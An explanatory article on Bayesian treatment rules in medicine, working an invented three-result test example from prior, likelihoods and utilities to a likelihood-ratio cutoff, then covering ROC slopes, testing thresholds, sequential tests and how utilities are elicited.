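# Bayesian treatment rules fixed in advance: from prior, test and utilities to a likelihood-ratio cutoff

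## What has to be stated before the data arrive?

A Bayesian treatment rule assigns each possible result of a diagnostic test an instruction to treat the patient or not. Its three inputs are how common the illness is, how often the test gives each result in ill people and in healthy people, and how good or bad it would be to treat, or not to treat, an ill or a healthy person. A doctor can write all of this down before seeing any result, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility then determines the instruction for each one. The method belongs to statistical decision theory, whose early textbooks drew their examples from factory inspection and electronics. Clinicians took it up in the 1970s.

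### One patient, two actions, three results

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a certain illness. The possible *actions* are to treat and not to treat. The possible *states* are ill and healthy, where "healthy" means only that the patient does not have this illness. The doctor cannot see the state, and the choice of action does not change it. The doctor can see the *result* of a test, which is negative, doubtful or positive.

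A *decision rule* assigns an action to every possible result. "Treat if the test is positive" is incomplete because it doesn't tell the doctor what to do when the result is doubtful. With two actions (treat or don't treat) and three results (positive, doubtful or negative), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rules. These include treating everybody, treating nobody, and absurd rules such as treating only the people who test negative.

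*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the standard list of what a decision maker has to specify: the possible actions, the possible states, the available experiments, their possible results, a utility for every combination of these, and a probability for every pairing of state and result. The example below leaves out the list of experiments because it has only one test, which costs nothing and does no harm.

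The cost of the test matters a good deal in other problems. Raiffa and Schlaifer considered an electronic component that needs adjusting with probability 0.3. The available test gives a warning for 80% of the components that need adjusting and 30% of those that do not. If the test is run, it is better to adjust the component after a warning and leave it alone otherwise. But the test is so expensive that the best course is to adjust the component without testing it (an expected utility of 82, compared with 76 with the test).

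### The numbers

The numbers below are invented and stay the same from here on. Of 1,000 people, 10% are ill. The *prior probability* of illness, meaning the probability before the test result, is therefore 10% for a person drawn at random from this group. A doctor who has more information about the patient, such as a telltale symptom, would start from a different prior.

The test behaves as follows.

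| Result | Probability in the ill | Probability in the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Doubtful | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Positive | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Statisticians call these numbers *likelihoods*. Each column adds up to 1, because everyone who takes the test gets exactly one of the three results. The rows don't have to add up to any particular number.

The last ingredient is a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is.

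| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ill | 0.80 | 0.40 |

These numbers are assumptions for now, and how to obtain them is a hard question. Two differences between them matter most. The *harm* H is what a healthy person loses through treatment, 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. The *benefit* B is what an ill person gains from it, 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. B is already net of side effects, because the 0.80 accounts for those the ill suffer. In this example the benefit is eight times the harm.

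An action's *expected utility* is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Without a test, treating a person from this group would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.935, and not treating would have 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.940, so not treating is slightly better. Treating all 1,000 people would give the 100 who are ill a total gain of 100 × 0.40 = 40 and the 900 who are healthy a total loss of 900 × 0.05 = 45. The loss is larger even though treatment helps an ill person eight times as much as it hurts a healthy one.

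Medicine adopted this simple set-up in 1975 through an article by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999), the model assumes that the patient either has one illness or does not, and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. It also assumes that an ill person who goes untreated misses a finite benefit and that a healthy person who is treated suffers a finite loss. A patient with two interacting illnesses, or a doctor choosing among four drugs, needs a bigger table, but the principle is the same.

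### From prior to posterior

A test result changes the probability of illness. The new figure is the *posterior probability*, and the formula that links it to the prior is Bayes' theorem, from a paper published in 1763 after Thomas Bayes's death. (The word "Bayesian" is much younger. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, showed that it entered the statistical vocabulary only in the twentieth century.)

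The theorem is easiest to use with *odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Write P(ill | result) for the probability of illness given a particular result. Then

P(ill | result) = P(ill) × P(result | ill) / P(result)

P(healthy | result) = P(healthy) × P(result | healthy) / P(result)

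Divide the first line by the second. The awkward term P(result), the overall frequency of that result in the group, cancels, and what remains is

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

where the *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability in the ill divided by its probability in the healthy. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of illness, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them where they were.

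The likelihood ratios for the three results are 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.143, 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 and 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Multiplying each by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives the posterior odds in the fifth column below, and the last column shows the corresponding probabilities.

| Result | Ill people | Healthy people | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10 | 630 | 0.143 | 1 to 63 | 1.6% |
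| Doubtful | 30 | 225 | 1.2 | 2 to 15 | 11.8% |
| Positive | 60 | 45 | 12 | 4 to 3 | 57.1% |

We can check the algebra with head counts. Of the 105 people who test positive, 60, or 57.1%, are ill.

The test gives a positive result to only 5% of healthy people, yet 43% of the people who test positive are healthy. These percentages are fractions of different groups. Of the 900 healthy people, 5% is 45 people, and those 45 make up 43% of the 105 positives. Healthy people outnumber the ill nine to one, so 5% of them is nearly as many people as the 60% of the ill whom the test detects. If half of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would produce 300 positives among the ill and 25 among the healthy, and only one positive in thirteen would belong to a healthy person. The test's likelihood ratio is 12 in both groups, which is a good reason to describe a test by its likelihood ratios and keep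 the prior separate.

The doubtful result raises the probability only from 10% to 11.8%, but the decision without a test was so close that even this small change could matter.

Whether to treat depends on the utilities as well as the posterior. A 57% chance of illness may not be enough to justify treatment, while a 1.6% chance would be enough if the illness were fatal and a glass of water would cure it. Dividing H/B by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that a result must reach before treating is the better choice.

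Raiffa and Schlaifer pointed out that a decision maker can start from probabilities other than a prior and a set of likelihoods. Someone with long records of how often each state and each result occurred together could take the joint probabilities directly from them. Someone else might know best how often each result occurs and what share of people with that result are ill, and could calculate the prior and likelihoods from those figures. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that starting from the prior and likelihoods was most common, because experience usually bears most directly on those numbers. A laboratory can measure a test's behaviour in people of known status once, and others can reuse the figures.

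### Where the idea came from

Rules fixed in advance are older than their Bayesian version. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could give valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis is true. They proposed looking instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not mislead their users too often in the long run. Such a rule rejects the hypothesis whenever some quantity computed from the observations passes a fixed value. It can go wrong by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is "this patient is healthy", the two errors are treating a healthy person and leaving an ill one untreated.

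Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to weigh one error against the other. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and remarked that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine. They saw that consequences matter but kept them out of the mathematics. They did the same with prior probabilities. In a companion paper of that year, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, they asked what a statistician could conclude whatever the prior.

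The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the consequences of decisions into the analysis. His 1939 paper already contained the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their later names, according to Schneeweiss (2005), *Abraham Wald*. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) set out the full theory. The experimenter starts with a numerical loss for each decision under each possible truth (a loss is, in effect, a utility with the sign reversed) and chooses a whole decision function, called a decision rule here. Wald showed that, for two hypotheses with known priors and equal losses for either mistake, the best function compares the likelihood ratio with the prior odds.

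Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. His interest in "Bayes solutions", the rules that some prior would recommend, was mathematical. He proved that under very general conditions they form what he called a complete class, meaning that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. So even a statistician who refuses to name a prior loses nothing by choosing among Bayes solutions.

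The American statistician Leonard J. Savage saw this as part of a long shift in statistics from asking what to say or believe under uncertainty to asking what to do. He traced the shift back at least to Gauss and credited Neyman with making it explicit in 1938. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) supplied what Wald had found missing by treating probability as personal, so that a decision maker can have a prior without any known frequency behind it. Savage recalled some years later that he had meant the idea to give a better justification for statistics as people already taught and practised it, and that it became clear only afterwards how much new work it could suggest.

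Raiffa and Schlaifer, at the Harvard Business School, made the theory usable for calculation. They denied any conflict with Neyman and Pearson, whose followers also wanted a decision maker to think hard about consequences and about which states deserve the most weight. In their view, the only real novelty was a formal way to include those judgments, which had previously been left to unaided intuition. Fienberg (2008), in a published conversation with Raiffa, credited their book with a "tremendous impact" on the Bayesian revival of the 1960s.

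Pauker and Kassirer then applied the method to clinical decisions in a 1975 article on whether to treat when the diagnosis is uncertain, and the example above derives directly from that article. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the choice of whether to test and derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them.

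Some 25 years after the first article, Gouvernet and colleagues judged that it had done much to bring such methods into medicine. They named as obstacles people's poor grasp of probabilities, the difficulty of measuring utilities, and clinicians' dislike of letting cost influence treatment. They also noted that most published uses concerned health programmes and medical spending, and thought it natural that a method based on averages would be accepted more readily for populations than for individual patients.

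## How do the prior, the test and the utilities produce a cutoff?

The utilities alone determine how probable illness must be for treatment to be the better choice. The prior and the test then determine which results make illness that probable.

### The treatment threshold

Let q be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything the doctor knows at the moment of deciding. With the utilities of the example, treating has an expected utility of 0.80q + 0.95(1 − q), and not treating has 0.40q + 1.00(1 − q). Treating is therefore ahead by 0.40q − 0.05(1 − q), or in general by

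qB − (1 − q)H

where B and H are again the benefit to the ill and the harm to the healthy. Treating is better when qB is larger than (1 − q)H, which happens when the odds of illness, q/(1 − q), are larger than H/B. The two actions are equally good when q equals the *treatment threshold*

**p\* = H / (H + B)**

In the example p\* is 0.05/0.45 = 11.1%, or odds of 1 to 8. (At exactly p\* either action will do. The convention here is to treat.)

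Treating patients whose probability of illness is 11.1% produces no net gain or loss in utility, even though eight of every nine don't have the illness. The one ill patient gains 0.40, and the eight healthy ones lose 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 in total.

The threshold goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 article. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H). If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. It is much lower for a safe and effective treatment. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer from the US Institute of Medicine, suggests that it may be under 10% for antibiotics against pneumonia. The primer also reports that when a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung is allergic to the contrast agent needed for the definitive test, many physicians say they would start anticoagulants at a 5 to 10% probability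 of a clot. Physicians who do so are acting as if the benefit were 9 to 19 times the harm.

### From the threshold to the likelihood ratio

The doctor should treat when the posterior odds of illness are at least H/B. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives a condition on the likelihood ratio alone. With p as the prior,

**treat if the likelihood ratio is at least [(1 − p) / p] × [H / B]**

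In the example, the cutoff is 9 × 0.125 = 1.125. Only the positive result (likelihood ratio 12) and the doubtful one (1.2) exceed it, so the doctor treats after either of these. Comparing the posterior probabilities with the 11.1% threshold leads to the same actions.

The cutoff is also the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. It is slightly above 1 here because the prior, 10%, is slightly below the threshold, so the doctor would not treat by default and needs some evidence of illness before treating. If 20% of the group were ill, the cutoff would fall to 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. The doctor would then treat by default and withhold treatment only if the result was fairly strong evidence against illness.

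Head counts show what the rule achieves. The figures below are utility units per 1,000 people, compared with treating nobody.

| Result | Ill people | Healthy people | Gain to the ill if treated | Loss to the healthy if treated | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 45 | 24.00 | 2.25 | +21.75 |
| Doubtful | 30 | 225 | 12.00 | 11.25 | +0.75 |
| Negative | 10 | 630 | 4.00 | 31.50 | −27.50 |

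Treating after positive and doubtful results gains 22.5 units, more than any of the other seven complete rules. A perfect test would gain 40, because the doctor would treat all 100 ill people and nobody else. Nearly all of the 22.5 units come from treating people with positive results. Treating people with doubtful results makes little difference, because the 30 who are ill gain almost exactly what the 225 who are not ill lose.

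### Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters

The four utilities enter the cutoff only through H/B, so the choice of utility scale doesn't affect the cutoff. Multiplying all four by 100 multiplies H and B by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged, and adding 5 to each changes neither H nor B.

It is less obvious that the severity of the illness drops out too. Suppose the illness were worse, with utilities of 0.60 for a treated ill person and 0.20 for an untreated one, instead of 0.80 and 0.40. Treatment would still gain an ill person 0.40, and the cutoff would still be 1.125. A severe illness justifies treating on weaker evidence only if treatment does more good in the severe illness than in the mild one. (Often it does, which is probably why severity seems relevant in its own right.)

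Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, use the ratio to avoid specifying four utilities. They think doctors have not adopted Pauker and Kassirer's method more widely mainly because it requires quantifying every cost and benefit beforehand. They instead compute (1 − q)/q from the probability of illness q. Treatment is worthwhile if B is at least that many times H, which means at least 4 times H when q is 20%.

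Nixon and colleagues work through the case of a 40-year-old woman with chest pain whose urine culture shows bacteria, although she has no urinary symptoms. Her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%, so treating her now makes sense only if failing to treat is at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They judged that failing to treat is worse, but not 16 times as bad, and recommended waiting. They could decide this without putting a number on the harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

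By the same calculation, treatment in the invented example is worthwhile if the ratio of benefit to harm is above 0.75 after a positive result, 7.5 after a doubtful one and 63 after a negative one. The example assumes a ratio of 8, so the doctor treats after positive and doubtful results. A doctor who put the ratio at 7 would treat only after a positive result.

These figures also show when the test becomes irrelevant. If the benefit is more than 63 times the harm, treating everyone is best, including those who test negative. If it is less than three quarters of the harm, treating nobody is best. The same thing happens when the utilities stay fixed and the prior moves:

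| Prior probability of illness | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0% | Above 12 | Treat nobody |
| 1.0% to 9.4% | 12 down to 1.2 | Treat after a positive result |
| 9.4% to 46.7% | 1.2 down to 0.143 | Treat after a positive or doubtful result |
| Above 46.7% | Below 0.143 | Treat everybody |

In the top and bottom rows, all three likelihood ratios lie on the same side of the cutoff. If treatment helps the ill and does not harm the healthy, the cutoff is zero and everyone should be treated. If treatment does not help the ill, B is zero or negative, so the cutoff formula, which divides by B, does not apply. In that case nobody should be treated, as long as treatment harms the healthy.

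### When the test gives a number

Many laboratory tests give a number on a continuous scale instead of one of three labels. Suppose scores in healthy people follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores in ill people follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the ill curve at x divided by the height of the healthy curve, which simplifies to

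LR(x) = exp(2x − 2)

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have likelihood ratios of 0.14, 1 and 7.4. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to the cutoff of 1.125 and taking logarithms gives a score of x = 1 + ln(1.125)/2 = 1.06.

The doctor therefore treats everyone who scores 1.06 or more. That includes about 83% of the ill (the rule's *sensitivity*) and about 14% of the healthy (its *false-positive rate*). In a group of 1,000, the doctor treats 83 ill people and 130 healthy ones, for a net gain of about 26.5 units.

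Changing the prior moves the score cutoff even if the test stays the same. If only 1% of the group were ill, the likelihood-ratio cutoff would be 12.4 and the score cutoff 2.26. The doctor would then treat about 40% of the ill and 1.2% of the healthy.

This use of decision theory is as old as the treatment threshold. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein's *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* (1975) appeared in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, dated July 31, 1975, as Pauker and Kassirer's first article. They described how to choose a cutoff on a continuous test and noted that the choice depends on whether the physician cares about health costs, financial costs or the information content of the test.

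Many researchers choose a cutoff with a simpler method, the Youden index. It picks the score at which sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is largest, which is the score with a likelihood ratio of 1. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) points out that this method is right only when the prior and the utilities balance, that is, when pB = (1 − p)H.

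In the example they almost do, so the Youden cutoff of 1.00 is close to 1.06. At a prior of 1%, the Youden cutoff is still 1.00, and the doctor treats 16% of a very large healthy group. This leaves the 1,000 people about 4.5 units worse off than if nobody were treated, while the cutoff of 2.26 leaves them 1.0 unit better off. For COVID-19 antibody tests, de Paula and colleagues estimated that replacing the Youden cutoff reduced the expected loss from misclassification by up to 63% when one kind of error was counted as worse than the other.

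Some prediction models combine several measurements into an estimated probability of illness. The doctor can compare this estimate directly with p\* if the model's prior suits the patient. For a fixed prior, the estimate increases with the likelihood ratio, as *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* notes, so ranking patients by either one gives the same order.

### The slope of the ROC curve

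Researchers often describe a test by its *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. Each possible cutoff gives one point on the curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical axis. A cutoff so high that nobody is treated gives the bottom left corner. Lowering the cutoff moves the point up and to the right until everyone is treated, at the top right corner.

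Suppose the doctor lowers the score cutoff slightly and so also treats people in a thin band of scores just below the old cutoff. Sensitivity rises by the share of ill people whose scores fall in that band, and the false-positive rate rises by the share of healthy people whose scores do. The slope of the ROC curve there is the first share divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a score in the band. Treating people in the band is worthwhile as long as this slope is at least [(1 − p)/p] × [H/B]. The best score cutoff is therefore where the slope equals this likelihood-ratio cutoff. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* credits this formula to a 1978 article by C. E. Metz.

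The ROC curve of the three-result test has three straight segments. It runs from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.60) with slope 12, then to (0.30, 0.90) with slope 1.2, and then to (1, 1) with slope 0.143. The doctor should operate at (0.30, 0.90), because the slope is above 1.125 before that point and below 1.125 after it.

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) considers screening for a slow-growing cancer. Early detection gains half a year of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years because surgery is dangerous for the people screened. If 10% of the population is ill, the best slope is 0.90, which on the test considered gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. If 1% is ill, the best slope is 9.9, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate fall to 42% and 1%. The programme would then deliberately miss more than half of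 the cancers, because a more sensitive cutoff would do more harm than good.

The formula can be applied directly to real data. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) reproduces a textbook data set of 109 patients. Each patient's scan received one of five grades, and a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, established the patient's true condition.

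| Grade | Healthy (58) | Ill (51) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −− | 33 | 3 | 0.10 |
| − | 6 | 2 | 0.38 |
| +− | 6 | 2 | 0.38 |
| + | 11 | 11 | 1.14 |
| ++ | 2 | 33 | 18.8 |

With a prior of 10% and a benefit of eight times the harm, the cutoff is again 1.125, and the doctor would treat only the top two grades, with the + grade barely above the cutoff. Taking the prior from the table, where 47% of the patients are ill, would wrongly lower the cutoff to 0.14, and the doctor would treat everyone except those graded −−. De Paula and colleagues warn against this because when researchers recruit ill and healthy people separately, the mix in the study reflects their recruiting and not how common the illness is.

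### One cutoff on the score is not always enough

The rule always has a single cutoff on the likelihood ratio. It has a single cutoff on the test score only if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. Two normal distributions have this property if their standard deviations are equal, but not if they differ.

Suppose the ill still have a mean score of 2 but a standard deviation of 2, while the healthy stay at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then 0.375x² + 0.5x − 1.193. Because of the squared term, the ratio is high at both ends of the scale. It reaches 1.125 at x = 1.32 and x = −2.65, so the best rule is to treat people who score above 1.32 or below −2.65 and nobody in between. Very low scores are evidence of illness because, though rare in both groups, they are rarer among the healthy.

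The lower region matters little here because it contains only about 1 ill person and 3.6 healthy people per 1,000, and treating them adds 0.2 units to a gain of 21.1. A doctor would also want to see some real patients with such scores before treating anyone based on the far tail of a fitted curve. In other cases both ends matter. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve* gives the example of haemoglobin in pregnancy, where both very low and very high levels can lead to low birth weight.

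If the ill have the *less* variable scores, the treatment region is a band in the middle of the scale. In general, the region can have any shape. Schniter (2002), in *Hypothesis Testing*, a course handout for engineers, warns students not to assume that a likelihood-ratio rule amounts to comparing the observation with one number. Sacchetto and Gasparini complain that researchers still use single cutoffs when the variances are unequal. Single cutoffs then produce an ROC curve with a "hook", and the curve based on the likelihood ratio is at least as high everywhere.

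*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) shows that with unequal variances there may be no best finite score cutoff, in which case the best single-cutoff rule is to classify everyone the same way. The full likelihood-ratio rule can also give everyone the same decision. In the example with the more variable ill group, the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.26, so no score is strong evidence of health, and the doctor should treat everyone once the prior is above about 33%. With equal standard deviations this doesn't happen, because an extreme enough score can outweigh any prior.

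### Treatment that prevents the disease

The formula p\* = H/(H + B) assumes that treatment does not change whether the patient has the illness. This is true by definition if the patient is already ill or already healthy, but it can be false if the question is whether someone will fall ill later.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, separates two extreme cases of the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment for a person at risk. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, for example, surveillance would mean periodic mammograms and examinations, and aggressive treatment could mean preventive drugs or a mastectomy.

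If treatment makes the disease less severe without changing its probability, Manski's threshold is H/(H + B), which is 11.1% with the example's utilities.

If treatment always prevents the disease, nobody is ever both treated and ill, and the utility of 0.80 plays no part. Everyone who has treatment ends up at 0.95. Manski's threshold is then the harm to a healthy person divided by the whole loss from falling ill untreated:

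(1.00 − 0.95) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.05 / 0.60 = 8.3%

The threshold is still H/(H + B), but B is now 0.55 instead of 0.40, because treatment raises the utility of a person who would otherwise have fallen ill from 0.40 to 0.95. The likelihood-ratio cutoff drops from 1.125 to 0.82. The doctor's action after each of the three test results stays the same, but without a test the doctor should now treat everyone, because the 10% prior is above the 8.3% threshold.

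Many treatments lie between these extremes. With the same numbers, a treatment that prevented half the cases and made the rest mild (a utility of 0.80) would have a threshold of 9.5%. Manski's general rule covers such treatments by comparing the expected utilities of the two options, using the probability of disease under each.

Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a related error that can occur when the diagnosis is itself the event that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot is diagnosed with a recurrence only when a scan shows a second clot. An analyst who uses the risk of a clot as the probability of disease, and uses it again to work out the utility of being ill, counts it twice. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. The threshold is then the harm of treatment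 divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of second clots, and its bleeding risk is as bad as a 2% chance of a clot. It is worth taking when the risk of a second clot without it is above 2.5%.

### When is it worth testing at all?

A test can help a patient only if at least one possible result would change what the doctor does. With the three-result test, only a positive result could lead to treatment at very low priors. It multiplies the odds of illness by 12, and the threshold odds are 1 to 8, so the prior odds must be at least 1 to 96, a probability of about 1.0%. At high priors, only a negative result could lead the doctor to withhold treatment. It divides the odds by 7, so it brings them below 1 to 8 only if they start below 7 to 8, a probability of 46.7%. A free and harmless test is therefore useful only when the prior probability is between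 1.0% and 46.7%.

If a test itself lowers utility, the possibility that it will change the action is not enough to justify using it. Suppose the test lowers the utility of everyone tested by 0.002, perhaps because it is uncomfortable or occasionally causes an infection.

At the lower end, the alternative to testing is treating nobody, and a doctor who tests would treat only the positives. For a prior of p, the ill gain 0.60 × 0.40 × p = 0.24p and the healthy lose 0.05 × 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.0025(1 − p). The difference equals 0.002 when p is about 1.9%. At the upper end, the alternative is treating everybody, and testing lets the doctor spare those who test negative. The healthy gain 0.70 × 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.035(1 − p) and the ill lose 0.10 × 0.40 × p = 0.04p. The difference equals 0.002 when p is 44%.

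| | Start testing above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Free, harmless test | 1.0% | 46.7% |
| Test that costs 0.002 | 1.9% | 44% |

These are the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, applied to a test with three results. Testing is most valuable when the prior is at the treatment threshold of 11.1%, where it gains about 26.7 units per 1,000 people. If the test itself lowered a patient's utility by more than 0.027, it would not be worth doing at any prior.

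*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of a test that is nearly useless for a patient with a high prior. A patient with the typical chest pain of angina has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would treat at probabilities well under 76%, so they should treat such a patient without ordering the test.

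The utilities can move the testing zone a long way. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) report thresholds from a study that asked participants what they would do for imaginary HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, the answers implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% and a testing zone from 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable patient, who might not survive a missed diagnosis, the treatment threshold was 3.4% and the testing zone ran from 0.08% to 23%. Both zones are for the same rapid molecular test, Xpert MTB/RIF. A patient with a 30% probability of tuberculosis should therefore be tested if stable and treated at once if unstable.

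De Rooij and colleagues calculate the zone without the cost of the test, and add that an invasive or scarce test may not be worth using on a patient whose probability is barely inside it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* includes the price of the rapid test in its thresholds. It compares them with the probability of malaria among feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso, separately for each age group and season, and concludes that there is no reason to test where the probability lies outside the zone.

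### More than one test

The same reasoning applies after a test, with the posterior from the first result as the prior for the next decision. Suppose the doctor may repeat the three-result test once, each use lowers utility by 0.002, and the test's errors on the two occasions are independent. After a negative result the probability of illness is 1.6%, below the testing zone of 1.9% to 44%, so the doctor neither treats nor tests again. After a positive result it is 57.1%, above the zone, so the doctor treats immediately. After a doubtful result it is 11.8%, so the doctor tests again. Treating all 255 people with doubtful results gained only 0.75 units. Testing them again, and treating those whose second result is doubtful or positive, gains about 6.9 units after subtracting the utility lost to the second test.

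Independence is a strong assumption, because whatever made the first result misleading may still be present the second time. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* notes that researchers seldom check it.

The option of further tests widens the zone. If the doctor could use the test three times in all, a patient at 1.6% after one negative result would only just be worth testing again. The second test would be more valuable because a positive result would lead to a third test instead of an immediate decision.

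Wald worked out the general idea in the 1940s for observations that arrive one at a time. His sequential test sets two limits on the likelihood ratio of all the data so far. The investigator keeps sampling while the ratio is between the limits, and accepts one hypothesis or the other as soon as the ratio crosses one of them (*(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, 2026). Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem is about error rates and involves no prior, but the proof uses a Bayesian argument, according to *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026).

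In medical investigations, however, each stage is a different test with a different cost. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, work backwards from the last stage, where the doctor can only treat or not treat, so the expected loss is easy to calculate. At each earlier stage, the doctor compares the expected loss from acting at once with the cost of the next test plus the expected loss after it. The doctor therefore orders another test only if it should reduce the expected loss by more than it costs.

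Foo and Chang tried this on four existing data sets, covering breast tumours, heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. The best stage at which to stop differed between data sets and was not always the one with the most accurate predictions. In these calculations, they assumed that the next stage would be the last. They acknowledge that this undervalues further testing, so it may sometimes be best to continue testing for longer than their results suggest.

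## Where do the utilities come from?

Every cutoff so far depends on a harm of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.40, both of which are made up. A real decision maker can ask people how they would trade one outcome against another, or work backwards from the thresholds doctors already use.

### What a utility number claims

A utility describes which gambles a person would accept. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some set of numbers. Those numbers are the person's utilities. In the usual modern wording, the conditions are:

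- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences never run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third prospect into both, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

People often violate the last condition. Cutting a risk of death from 1% to zero usually feels worth more than cutting it from 21% to 20%, although expected utility gives both cuts the same value.

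The theorem leaves the scale open. We can pick any two outcomes, set the worse at 0 and the better at 1, and the person's preferences then determine all the other utilities. If 0 is death and 1 is being healthy and untreated, the example's 0.40 means that untreated illness is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of health and a 60% chance of death. On the same scale, H = 0.05 would mean that a healthy person would run a 5% risk of death to avoid one needless treatment. That might fit an operation with lasting damage, but hardly a course of tablets. If 0 were a milder outcome, H = 0.05 would be unremarkable. All the utilities in a problem must therefore share the same end points, as Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie point out in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*. Dividing an H measured against death by a B measured against something milder gives a meaningless ratio.

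### Asking people

The *standard gamble* measures utilities by applying the definition directly. An interviewer asks the respondent to choose between living in some state of ill health for certain and a gamble between full health and death, and varies the chance of full health until the respondent has no preference. If that happens at 80%, the state has a utility of 0.8.

The *time trade-off* involves no risk. The respondent chooses between, say, ten years with frequent headaches and a shorter life in full health. Someone who finds seven healthy years just as good gives life with frequent headaches a weight of 7/10 = 0.7. (Both figures are examples from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*.) Health economists multiply such weights by time to get *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, so ten years with headaches count as seven.

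That multiplication assumes that the weight doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked people in the UK to value osteoarthritis with a ten-year horizon and again with their own remaining life expectancy. People tended to give lower values when the horizon was their life expectancy.

The two methods also give different weights. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked the same 97 students in Rotterdam both questions, and the students had to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The standard gamble gave a weight 0.09 to 0.13 higher for all three health states in the study.

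Lipman and colleagues traced the gap to ways in which people depart from expected utility. One is loss aversion. A respondent who takes the ill health as the starting point sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. Suppose the true weight is u and losses count double, which was the median in this study. The respondent is then indifferent when p(1 − u) = 2(1 − p)u, which gives

u = p / (p + 2(1 − p))

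A respondent who demands a 75% chance of full health has a true weight of 0.60, but the standard gamble records 0.75. The students also tended to underrate large probabilities, which raises the standard gamble weight further. Loss aversion raises the time trade-off weight too, since people dislike giving up years, but misjudged probabilities can't affect it.

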